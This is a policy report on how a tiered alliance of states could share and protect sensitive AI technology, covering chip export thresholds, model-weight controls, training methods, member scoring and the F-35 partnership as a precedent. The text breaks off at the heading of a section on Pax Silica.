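# Tiered alliances for developing and protecting sensitive AI technology

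## Why allies would share sensitive AI technology, and what a tiered alliance is

A tiered technology alliance is a group of states that agree to develop, use and protect a sensitive technology together. The alliance sorts its members into tiers, which determine what each member may receive and what it must do in return. Policy analysts in Washington have proposed such an alliance for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments already run several of its parts, but nobody has combined them.

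Allies have a reason to share sensitive AI technology because the resources needed to build a frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the highest capability available, are spread across several countries. These resources include specialised chips, machines to make those chips, fast memory, electricity, money and skilled people. American firms lead in chip design. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and South Korean firms make most of the high-speed memory that sits beside the processors. Other resources are spread among the members of Pax Silica, a US-led and non-binding partnership on AI supply chains. According to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Japan has chip manufacturing expertise, Israel and the United Kingdom have niches in chip design, India has engineers, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar have energy and state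 capital.

Whether the United States needs all this help is debatable. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy organisation, grants that the country is large enough to innovate on its own. SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on Allies & Partners* argues for working with partners because their resources and markets could decide the competition with China. Its examples are Japan's 20 gigawatts of idle nuclear capacity and Canada's hydropower, either of which could run large data centres. This argument is about speed, so it is stronger for inputs that take longer to replace. New American power stations could eventually replace Canadian electricity, but replacing ASML would probably take far longer. The other allies more clearly need help, since each has only a few of the inputs.

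Partners who cannot get American technology may also buy Chinese technology. SCSP's example is Jordan, a close defence and intelligence partner of the United States that has turned to the Chinese company Huawei for its digital development.

But sharing has one large drawback. Every new recipient is another target for thieves, and could also pass the technology on to someone the supplier would have refused. Export officials call the second problem diversion.

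### What allies can share, and how it leaks

Allies can share chips, model weights, training methods, or access to a model that someone else runs. A country may be able to protect some of these well but not others.

Chips leak when somebody ships them onward. In late 2025 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, sent a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips to a customer in Malaysia as a sample unit. By November 2026 the rack was in a data centre in Shanghai. Gigabyte said it had obtained every required permit and signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Accounts of Malaysian law conflict. The Rakyat Post reports that the government admits it has no specific law against physical re-export, while Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes a permit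 requirement in force since July 2025.

Nobody knows how large this traffic is. US authorities count 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. A press investigation reported that a single network of companies moved 240,000 chips into China, but Reuters could not verify the report, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*.

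A Chinese company barred from buying a processor can also rent time on one in a third country and send its work there over the internet. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes such remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the hardware or software. Chips are still the easiest of the four assets to track, because they carry serial numbers, which Gigabyte used to trace its rack, and because a diverted rack cannot be copied like a file.

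Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds a copy can run the model without its developer. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, singled them out for protection because they are the product of everything expensive in building a model: computing power, data and improvements in method. Its report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model costs an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words. These figures are for an older generation of models, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of using a stolen one attracts thieves. An attacker can take weights by breaking into a network or by recruiting an insider. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, which makes an unauthorised transfer easier to notice.

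Once someone else has a copy of a model, the developer cannot recall it. The new holder can duplicate the file and run it on any suitable machines without contacting the developer, who cannot cut off access or see how the model is used. RAND found at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

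Training methods, which include the techniques and design know-how that make a model cheaper or better, are harder still to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 (2^(12/8)) in a year. A rival that stole a year's worth of methods could therefore get nearly three times as much out of the chips it already had. This is an upper limit, since the rival might have discovered some of the methods itself.

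Such knowledge sits in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of it is short enough to pass on in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes of attack. The experts they consulted rated spying through human contacts and exploiting weaknesses in the defender's staff and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. An engineer who says too much at a conference may never know they leaked anything. The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. This is awkward for allies because they work together to pool what they know.

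Access to a running model exposes the least. The user sends a question over a network and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. This is enough for most uses. Users can still use the answers to cause harm, or lend an account to someone outside the alliance. If they collect enough answers, they can also train a second model to imitate the first (distillation), though the imitation may fall short of the original. The supplier can monitor the traffic, limit it and cut it off. Cutting it off stops further use of the original model, but users keep the answers they already have and any imitation trained on them.

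This makes remote access the natural offer to a partner whose security is in doubt. The partner may be wary, because a ministry that relies on a foreign model for its daily work can lose it overnight, and the supplier can use its power to stop misuse to apply pressure as well.

### What makes an alliance tiered

A tiered alliance shares each asset only with the members that can protect it. States with the strongest security might exchange training methods and store one another's model weights. Others might import large numbers of chips under inspection, and a wider group might use models over a network without ever holding the weights. SCSP has proposed a similar arrangement, with an inner group modeled on Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Members that receive more benefits take on more duties. A state can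 move up as its security improves, but even a loyal ally belongs in an outer tier while its laboratories are insecure.

One alternative to a tiered alliance is an open institution like the United Nations, which admits rivals as well as allies. It can set common standards, but it cannot hold anything that some members want to keep from others.

A single-tier pact gives all its members the same access. If the founders admit only states with excellent security, they may have to do without Gulf energy and capital or Indian engineering talent, but if they admit every useful state, they can share only what the least secure member can protect.

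Separate bilateral deals avoid that choice because the supplier can set different terms for each partner. But goods and people move between partners, so a smuggler can go through the one with the laxest agreement. A strict partner therefore gains little from its controls if its neighbour has promised less. Bilateral deals also leave each smaller state to bargain alone with the main supplier. Common tiers would give smaller states published terms to cite, although a dominant supplier could still write most of them.

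One problem with tiers is that states dislike being ranked low. In January 2025 the United States sorted countries into three groups for chip exports under its AI Diffusion Rule. The Atlantic Council reports that the UAE, India and Singapore, which were in the middle group, objected to the idea that they had to stay at least a generation behind the frontier. The United States never enforced the rule. The rule set up tiers but not an alliance, because one government assigned every country's tier and the other countries had promised nothing in return.

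### Export licences and extraterritorial control

Governments mostly control the spread of sensitive AI technology through export law. An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item, or controlled knowledge, to a named foreign recipient. Since 19 November 2026, a company sending advanced AI chips to a Singaporean firm in Singapore has needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil under the same requirement, with an exclusion for recipients headquartered in the United States. BIS decides case by case. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*, it considers how well the destination's export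 controls work and how far the destination cooperates on enforcement. Governments can therefore use licences to bargain with each other as well as to check individual sales.

A licence does much less to control what happens after delivery, in a country where the supplier's police have no authority. Extraterritorial control is meant to fill that gap: a state claims authority over items made or traded abroad because they contain or depend on its technology. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia already owns advanced chips that fall under US export law, and begins to rent a large amount of their computing power to a company headquartered in China. No chip crosses a border and neither company is American, but the data centre's operator must still get authorisation from BIS, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. BIS (2026) says the requirement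 is meant to stop customers from getting round existing restrictions by computing remotely in third countries.

The reach of this authority is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover computing capacity provided as a service, and had supported a bill in Congress to widen its powers. The authority is also limited in practice. According to Outlook India, Singapore says it does not enforce unilateral US export controls, although it prosecutes fraud and breaches of its own laws. Singapore has still cooperated with BIS. Business Today reports that in June 2025 Singaporean officers worked with BIS agents on an inspection of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips. Without a binding agreement, a government can withhold such help whenever it chooses. An alliance could require this help and offer access to sensitive AI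 technology in return, which is a stronger reason to form one than any general appeal to solidarity.

### The position in December 2026

No treaty yet provides for that exchange. Pax Silica is the broadest grouping, and on 15 November 2026 ten of its participants, including the United States, signed the San Francisco Declaration. The declaration defines sensitive technologies to include goods, software and knowledge, calls their protection a shared endeavour and promises working groups. It sets no tiers, licences or penalties. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text. The declaration uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because President Trump renamed the technology by executive order, as The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains.

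Binding rules on exports remain national. The American rules are detailed on chips but have become thinner on model weights, which a supplier cannot recall once it has shared them. The rule of November 2026 removed the specific control on weights that came with the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Defence and intelligence pacts have much more experience of guarding secrets. Five Eyes covers intelligence, and AUKUS, the pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, covers submarines and other military technology. Neither was set up for commercial AI. Companies that develop frontier models use their own access schemes to choose which customers may use their most restricted systems. A state can therefore sign the San Francisco Declaration but belong to neither pact, need a licence for its chips, and depend on a private firm's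 decision for access to the most restricted models.

### The decisions a designer must take

Combining these parts into one alliance requires a series of choices. Their order matters because a government cannot judge a candidate member until it knows what that member would have to protect.

1. Which AI technologies need protection, and which can members publish or trade freely?
2. Which states should the alliance admit, and at what tier?
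3. How much computing power may each tier import, and on what licence terms?
4. Which companies, staff and sites inside a member state may handle protected material?
5. What may members pass to one another, and who can forbid a further transfer?
6. How will members bring their export controls into line, and how will they detect a breach?
7. What protects a member from suddenly losing technology on which it has come to depend?
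8. Should members go beyond sharing and build a frontier model together?
9. What should the alliance offer to states outside it, and what should it ask of them?

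## Deciding which AI technologies to protect

A government that wants to protect a technology puts it on a control list of goods, software and technical knowledge that nobody may export without permission. For each entry, officials name the item, set a threshold that a seller can measure, and revise both as the technology changes. A numerical threshold lets exporters classify a product from its data sheet, whereas an entry for "advanced AI chips" would leave them to guess what counts as advanced.

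Numbers go out of date, though, and so do the formulas for calculating them. The United States once rated computers for export by their "composite theoretical performance". According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials dropped this measure because it ignored differences in computer architecture and arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. It also counted operations on short numbers, which complicated the calculation and, in the officials' view, did not improve security. Today's AI chips do most of their work on short numbers, so a formula that ignored those operations would miss most of what makes the chips useful.

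An alliance would therefore have to revise its list often, and it may be too slow to do so. BIS introduced its first AI chip controls in October 2022 and changed them five times by January 2025. Few groups of states could agree on changes that quickly. Giving long notice of each change also lets buyers stock up before it takes effect. The alliance could let a member list an item provisionally, with the entry lapsing after some months unless the other members confirm it.

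### A short list or a long one

A short list of protected technologies gives officials time to examine each application properly and gives allies fewer entries to argue over, but it may omit something important. A long list has fewer gaps, but exporters must check more products and officials must process more applications, so approval tends to become routine.

American companies complained about this burden after the October 2022 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records one commenter's estimate that the rule affected tens of millions of components, programs and other items. Another commenter predicted that smaller firms would either break the rule without knowing it or give up lawful sales to be safe. The bureau denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but it simplified the chip entry.

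A short list of protected technologies looks better for an alliance, because every member has to enforce every entry and a member with a small export office will enforce a long list badly. Items of only mild concern can go under a lighter procedure, in which the exporter notifies the government before shipping and officials step in only if something looks wrong. The United States has used such a procedure for some chips bound for China. Since January 2025, reviewers have asked about the buyer's military ties, the chip's memory bandwidth and whether the chips will go into a data centre cluster.

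### Chips

The US measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is based on the multiply-accumulate operation, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. AI models consist largely of these operations.

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (length in bits of the numbers used)

The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts one multiply-accumulate as two operations. Nvidia's H100, a data centre chip launched in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,800. On 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, but each number is twice as long, so the TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's rating merely by quoting its speed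 at a different precision.

A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. Without this measure, a designer could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) combines the two measures as follows, where 3A090.a is the more tightly controlled category.

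| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100's rating is more than three times the main limit. But ten chips rated just below 1,600 would together match one H100 on paper, and all ten would fall outside both categories. In practice they would perform worse, because they would lose time passing data to one another, and they would use more electricity. They would lose the most time when training a large model, which requires constant exchange between chips, and less when many chips process separate users' requests. A per-chip threshold therefore restricts training models more effectively than using them.

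TPP also leaves out memory. A chip that calculates quickly but receives data slowly will perform below its rating, and one with very fast memory may be more useful than its rating suggests. BIS dealt with part of this gap in December 2024 by controlling some high-bandwidth memory separately.

Under the US rule of November 2026, a data centre also may not provide companies based in China and certain other countries with a total of more than 12 million TPP of remote computing unless its chip suppliers have a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s, which agrees with the calculation above (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758). According to National Law Review, the limit also applies to the combined capacity of separate data centres that share work. A customer could presumably still rent smaller amounts at several unconnected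 sites, but could not easily use them for a single training run. The licence requirement covers only listed chips, so it does not apply to a data centre full of weaker ones.

After a chip is put on the control list, governments still have to decide who may buy it. In January 2026, the United States began deciding case by case whether to license exports of certain chips to China, instead of presuming that it would refuse (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The change covered Nvidia's H200, which has the same computing power as the H100 and more memory. The H200 stayed on the list throughout. Allies with a common list could therefore still reach opposite decisions on the same application, unless they also agree on when to refuse a licence.

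### Model weights

The United States has tried to control model weights only once. In January 2025 BIS created category 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with 10^26 or more operations. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing data did not.

If an H100 sustains 40 percent of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 30,000 of them would take a little over three months to reach 10^26 operations. BIS chose a threshold this high because models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved little.

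An exporter needed a licence for any destination, and BIS would normally refuse one unless the recipient was in the United States or one of 18 favoured places, mostly close allies. Companies headquartered in those places were usually exempt if they met security conditions. The control also covered weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Customers could still use a model over a network without a new licence.

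BIS justified the strictness by citing the damage a single leak could do. Nobody can recall leaked weights, and whoever holds them can more easily remove the developer's safeguards.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt. Modified versions were also exempt if the extra training used no more than 25 percent of the original computation or 2 × 10^25 operations, whichever was higher. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for now. Its examples of who benefits were independent safety researchers and small translation companies, who could not have built such models themselves.

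Under the exemption, a developer oddly needed a licence to send its weights to a single company in India but not to publish them to the whole world. This makes sense as a way to avoid pointless paperwork, since nobody can stop the export of a file that is already public, but it makes less sense if the purpose is to keep dangerous abilities away from hostile groups, who can also get the published weights. If an alliance copied the exemption, any one member's companies could undo the protection for all members by publishing a model of similar ability to the protected ones.

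Nobody found out how well the control worked, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The formal removal of 4E091 in November 2026 was part of a broader repeal, so it is weak evidence against controlling weights as such.

### Whether training compute measures danger

Category 4E091 used the number of training operations, usually called training compute, as a stand-in for how capable and therefore how dangerous a model was. Its main appeal is practical. Developers decide how much compute to use before they start training, so they know in advance whether a model will need a licence. A large training run also leaves evidence, because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Tests of dangerous abilities lack both advantages, because testers can only run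 them once a model exists, and the results depend on how hard the testers try.

Another argument for using training compute as the measure is researchers' finding that models trained with more of it generally perform better. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on this finding in its rule, but stated it for a fixed model architecture, and architectures change. The Bureau also conceded much of the case against the measure when it observed in the same rule that closed developers got more ability out of the same compute because they had better methods.

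*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that pace continued, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take about an eighth as many in January 2027, well below the old threshold. Category 4E091 had no way to lower its threshold in response. It exempted closed models that needed less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model, but that provision could only raise the threshold.

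In the same month as the rule, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on published tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so R1 may not have matched any model that 4E091 would have covered. Still, R1 showed that a model could approach the leading ones of its day with far less training compute than the threshold.

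DeepSeek reported that V3's training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Under the chip limit of November 2026, a data centre may rent up to roughly 750 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence, and a cluster of that size could do the same work in about five months. This estimate leaves out the experiments that come before a final training run, which can also use a lot of computing power. The limit would therefore obstruct a company trying to train the largest models, but not one trying to repeat what DeepSeek did in 2024.

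Two other developments weaken the link between training compute and ability. A model trained on another model's answers can gain abilities that its own training compute does not reflect. Newer models also often do better when they use more computing power on each answer, which a count of training operations does not include.

Whether a compute threshold is still useful depends on the alliance's aim. If the aim is to stay ahead of rivals, compute remains a fair guide, because the leading developers combine the best methods with the largest training runs. However, a fixed threshold may cover too many models as ordinary ones grow past it. If the aim is to stop a particular ability from spreading, such as useful help with making a biological weapon, the danger comes from smaller models that gain the ability without reaching the threshold. Changing the threshold cannot solve both problems, because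 raising it to exclude ordinary models could also exclude more of the models that have the dangerous ability.

A training-compute threshold is better used to decide which models to test. A developer planning a run above the threshold would tell its government and protect the weights provisionally from the start, and test results would then determine whether the protection stayed. Governments could also test smaller models if they had other reasons for concern. Testing costs more than measuring compute, and it requires testers whom every member trusts.

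The United States now has part of a system for deciding which AI technologies to protect, but allies can hardly adopt it. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that the framework exempted open-weight models, but that officials told AI companies in August they were considering including them. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, so allies that have not seen its criteria cannot match their own rules to them.

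### Training methods and test results

Training methods are much harder to list than chips or weights. A chip entry can state a performance limit without revealing how to build the chip. An entry for a secret training method would have to describe the method well enough for an exporter to recognise it, and publishing that description would reveal part of the secret.

Officials could avoid this by listing whatever knowledge is "required" to train a model above some threshold. Control lists already do this for chips and encryption products, with separate entries for the knowledge needed to develop or produce them. But the entry would have all the problems of the threshold, and it would not cover published research. It would mostly cover what companies already keep secret for commercial reasons, though leaking this knowledge abroad would become an export offence as well as a breach of contract.

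The other difficulty is that AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers. Under US law, telling a foreign national about controlled technology can count as an export even if the conversation takes place in the United States, so a strict rule on methods would require many licences for ordinary office conversations. BIS avoided this problem even for weights, by requiring no licence under category 4E091 for releases to staff of companies based in the United States or the 18 favoured places. A similar exemption for methods would cover the people most likely to take those methods to another employer, but a rule without one would drive away some of the researchers that an alliance needs.

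For these reasons, methods probably do not belong on a common export list, except where a government has already classified them. Companies can protect them better by limiting who knows what and by vetting the staff who know most.

Results from tests of dangerous abilities are easier to define. The US entry for encryption technology is a precedent because it includes technical data from evaluations of security features. An AI entry could cover the parts of a test that would help someone cause harm, such as the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards or a transcript in which the model corrected errors in a weapon design. It should leave out the general finding that a model has a dangerous ability, because allies need that finding to decide how to protect their own copies and the public has an interest in it too. The boundary will sometimes be unclear, since an attacker can also learn what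 to look for from a precise enough warning.

### The San Francisco Declaration's definition

The closest thing allies have to a common list is the definition of sensitive technologies in the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, which Tulsa Today reprints. It covers goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, and the components, inputs and means of production behind them. An item qualifies if its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by "hostile actors" would give them a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the participants. It also qualifies if its unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously threaten the participants' economic or national security.

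This is broad enough to include chips, weights, training methods and test results. That breadth suits a political statement by ten governments with different interests, but it does little to help officials decide on an application.

Suppose a South Korean company asks to sell high-bandwidth memory to a server maker in Malaysia, which supplies a data centre with Chinese customers. The licensing officer in Seoul can be fairly sure that the memory is essential to AI supply chains. But the declaration names no hostile actors, so she does not know whether the Chinese customers count. It also does not explain what makes an advantage "meaningful", or whether she should judge this shipment alone or all the shipments that might follow. The wording on unauthorised transfers does not help, because she is deciding whether to authorise this one. If "undue economic leverage" includes a commercial lead,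 she might have grounds to refuse a sale that carries no military risk.

The November 2026 rule gives American officers cruder tests for a shipment of AI chips. They check which country the customer's parent company is based in and whether the data centre provides such customers with more than 12 million TPP. These tests will sometimes give the wrong answer, but two officers with the same file should reach the same decision. The declaration proposes five working groups that could develop tests of this kind, including one on security and resilience, but none has a control list as its stated subject. Until the participants agree on a control list, an officer in Seoul may refuse a sale that an officer in Singapore or Abu Dhabi approves under the same definition.

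## Choosing members and sorting them into tiers

The licensing officer in Seoul would have an easier job if her government and its allies had agreed which states they trust, and with what. They could judge candidates on four criteria. Capability is what a state can add to the technology, such as chip factories or skilled researchers. Security practice is how well its government and companies keep secrets. Political alignment is how closely its interests match those of the other members. Contribution is the money, energy or raw materials it provides.

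Few states do well on all four. The Netherlands has ASML, but ASML wants to keep its Chinese customers. New Zealand belongs to Five Eyes and already guards American secrets, but it makes no advanced chips and has no frontier developer. The UAE can pay for and power large data centres, though American officials worried for years about its technology companies' links with China. Kazakhstan has useful minerals, but it belongs to both Pax Silica and a rival Chinese-led organisation, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

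The criteria also change at different speeds. A laboratory with enough money can improve its security in a few years, and inspectors can check whether it has. Political alignment can change after one election or one arms purchase, and nobody can reliably measure it in advance. Founders can therefore write a fairly objective rule for promoting a state whose security improves, but a rule about alignment will always leave room for the strongest member's opinion.

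A ranking does little good if states cannot tell what would move them up or down, or if moving up is not worth the effort. Countries in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule mostly responded to their ranking by complaining.

### Scoring partners

In *Agile Alliances*, Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to quantify these judgements. They worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They started with 38 countries and jurisdictions that had a defence treaty or security partnership with the United States and had at least announced a national AI strategy. Then they proposed ten joint projects and asked which partners would suit each one.

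The team chose or created 84 measures and used between 5 and 15 of them for each of the ten projects. Some, such as patents, publications and the number of AI experts, covered capability. Others covered compatibility with American interests and values. The weights varied by project, and the six countries with the highest average scores for a project became its "optimal partners".

| Joint project | Highest-scoring partners |
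|---|---|
| Preventing leaks of sensitive technical information | Germany, UK, Japan, Canada, France, Australia |
| Controlling exports of chip-making inputs | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore, Netherlands |
| Making military AI systems work together | Canada, Australia, UK, Germany, Italy, Japan |
| Exchanging AI talent | India, UK, Germany, France, Canada, South Korea |

No country appears on all ten lists. Japan and the United Kingdom each appear on nine, while Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, appears on one. These differences are a good reason to give a state a separate tier for each asset. Taiwan could be in the top tier for chip manufacturing and a lower one for training methods. But separate tiers are harder to negotiate and explain, and a government that ranks low on one asset will ask for a higher tier on another in compensation.

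The scores for preventing leaks can support opposite decisions about the same country. Imbrie and colleagues looked for countries that produced a lot of technical knowledge and seemed to attract Chinese interest, using measures they called crude, since few Chinese students knowingly take part in industrial espionage. Australia had about 128,000 Chinese students, and Germany had 46 Chinese professional and technology associations, the most of any country in the top six. The countries that thieves target most are sensible partners for investigating leaks, but a founder deciding who may store model weights would count the same exposure against them.

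Averaging scores can also hide weak security. Suppose one state scores 9 out of 10 for capability and 3 for security, while another scores 6 for both. With equal weights, both average 6. The first state might be an excellent partner for a research grant, but members should not send it a protected model. For anything that members cannot take back after a leak, it would be safer to set a minimum security score and compare capability only among the states that meet it.

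Some of the data were also thin. The team counted AI experts by searching LinkedIn for people with relevant doctorates, and found 204 in Japan and 1,861 in the United Kingdom, although Japan had about five times as many AI patents. LinkedIn is less popular in Japan, so the gap probably reflects LinkedIn use as much as the number of experts. Only 15 officials, representing 11 countries and the European Union (EU), answered a survey of governments. Twelve said their country or institution considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. The three with doubts represented the EU, Germany and France. Germany and France were among the partners the United States most wanted, appearing on eight and six of the ten lists respectively.

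A score like this gives a government little idea of how to move up. The government could encourage its researchers to publish more papers, but that would not make its laboratories any safer. The study's proposal for "AI economic zones", loosely modelled on Europe's Schengen Area of free movement, is better because it gives members a clear reason to comply. Countries that accept common rules on espionage and technology transfer would get visa waivers or free movement for researchers, and those that break the rules would lose some of these privileges. The proposal does not specify who would decide that a country had broken the rules.

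### The SCSP ladder

SCSP puts more weight on security. It wants the United States to map each partner's scientific capabilities, resources and security practices across critical technologies, then choose inner members that are useful and secure. These members would develop the most sensitive AI together and protect it as the Five Eyes countries protect top secret intelligence. Their companies could also work inside the alliance.

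Friendly states with weaker security would get finished products. SCSP bases this idea on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1950s programme, which offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to develop nuclear weapons. The AI version would supply either models with built-in guardrails or applications that do not expose the underlying weights. SCSP's examples include software that makes power grids more efficient, finds new drugs, monitors soil and crops, and spots irregularities in public spending. The alliance would also cooperate more widely on technologies that need little protection, and link this work to investment in mines and refineries.

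Withholding a model's weights is safer than sharing a model with guardrails, which SCSP treats as an alternative, because a recipient that holds the weights can remove the guardrails. The nuclear precedent supports withholding the weights. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974.

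Atoms for Peace had a clear condition for recipients, who had to give up nuclear weapons. SCSP asks recipients of safeguarded AI to help with non-proliferation, but on subjects "yet to be determined". It also wants partners to move up the tiers as their abilities grow, but it gives no criteria or procedure for promotion or demotion. Its closest suggestion to a route for promotion is that allies help partners adopt American-led or American-backed platforms. This might replace Huawei's equipment and so remove one source of risk, but it would not stop an employee from copying a file.

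The incentives are more promising than the rules. SCSP proposes a Strategic Competition Bank, open only to allies, which could pay to modernise and secure members' digital infrastructure. This would help poorer states afford the improvements that a higher tier requires. Some may still choose to stay in an outer tier, because a government that mainly wants better crop forecasts and a subsidised data centre can get both there without paying for the guards, vetting and secure buildings that an inner tier requires.

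### Buying a place in the F-35 programme

Defence ministries have already tried sorting partners by how much they pay. When the United States began full development of the F-35 fighter, it invited allies to share the cost at three levels, and eight joined in 2001 and 2002.

| Level | Partners | Approximate payment towards development |
|---|---|---|
| I | United Kingdom | $2 billion |
| II | Italy, Netherlands | $1 billion (Italy), $800 million (Netherlands) |
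| III | Turkey, Canada, Australia, Denmark, Norway | $100 million to $175 million each |

Partners that paid more got more posts in the programme office and more influence over the design. The United Kingdom, which joined first, helped write the requirements and choose between the Lockheed Martin and Boeing designs. Level III partners got early information about the aircraft and a representative in the office, but had little say over its requirements. Companies from every partner country could bid for contracts, which the programme awarded on value for money. It did not promise any country a fixed share of the work.

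This method is attractive because money is easy to measure. A finance ministry could see roughly what each level cost, and nobody had to publicly judge an ally's loyalty or security. Partners that planned to buy many aircraft and wanted the design to suit them also had a good reason to pay more.

But a partner's level did not determine whether it could see the software. An air force that cannot change the F-35's software has to rely on the Americans to add a new weapon or prepare the aircraft for a new threat. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the British minister for defence procurement, told US senators that Britain could not buy the aircraft without the technology it needed to operate them independently. President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced in May that Britain would have "operational sovereignty" over its F-35s, and Drayson signed Britain up for the next stage of the programme in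 December. Three years later, an American programme official said no partner would receive the source code itself.

Britain had bought the top level of membership but still had to fight for the software it most wanted, because American export licences and disclosure rules governed that separately. It could threaten to withdraw a very large order, which gave it much more leverage than a Level III partner with the same complaint would have had. An AI alliance could easily have the same problem. If an inner member expects its payment for a shared data centre to entitle it to the weights of the models trained there, the founding agreement should confirm this before it pays.

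The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 after Turkey ordered the S-400, a Russian air defence system. Turkey had planned to buy 100 aircraft, and its companies made more than 900 of the F-35's parts. American officials feared that Russia could use the S-400 to learn how to detect the F-35 if Turkey operated both. The United States stopped sending F-35 equipment to Turkey in April and halted the training of Turkish pilots in June. The first S-400 parts arrived on 12 July, and the White House announced Turkey's removal five days later. Turkish officials objected that the partnership agreement did not let one partner expel another.

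Turkey had been paying its share, but it lost its place over security and political alignment, which the three levels did not measure. Although American officials had warned Turkey repeatedly, they worked out the penalties after it had ordered the S-400. If the programme's rules had listed such a purchase as grounds for suspension, Turkey would have known the penalty before it signed the Russian contract, though it might have signed anyway.

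Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, estimated that moving Turkey's F-35 work elsewhere would cost the United States $500 million to $600 million, and that Turkey would lose more than $9 billion in work over the life of the programme. Some Turkish parts stayed in the supply chain long after the removal was announced because new suppliers needed time. An AI alliance would find ASML or South Korea's memory makers much harder to replace than Turkey's suppliers. A state would be given its tier because of capabilities like these, which would also make it hard to demote. The threat of removal is therefore least credible against the members that could do the most damage.

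### Pax Silica

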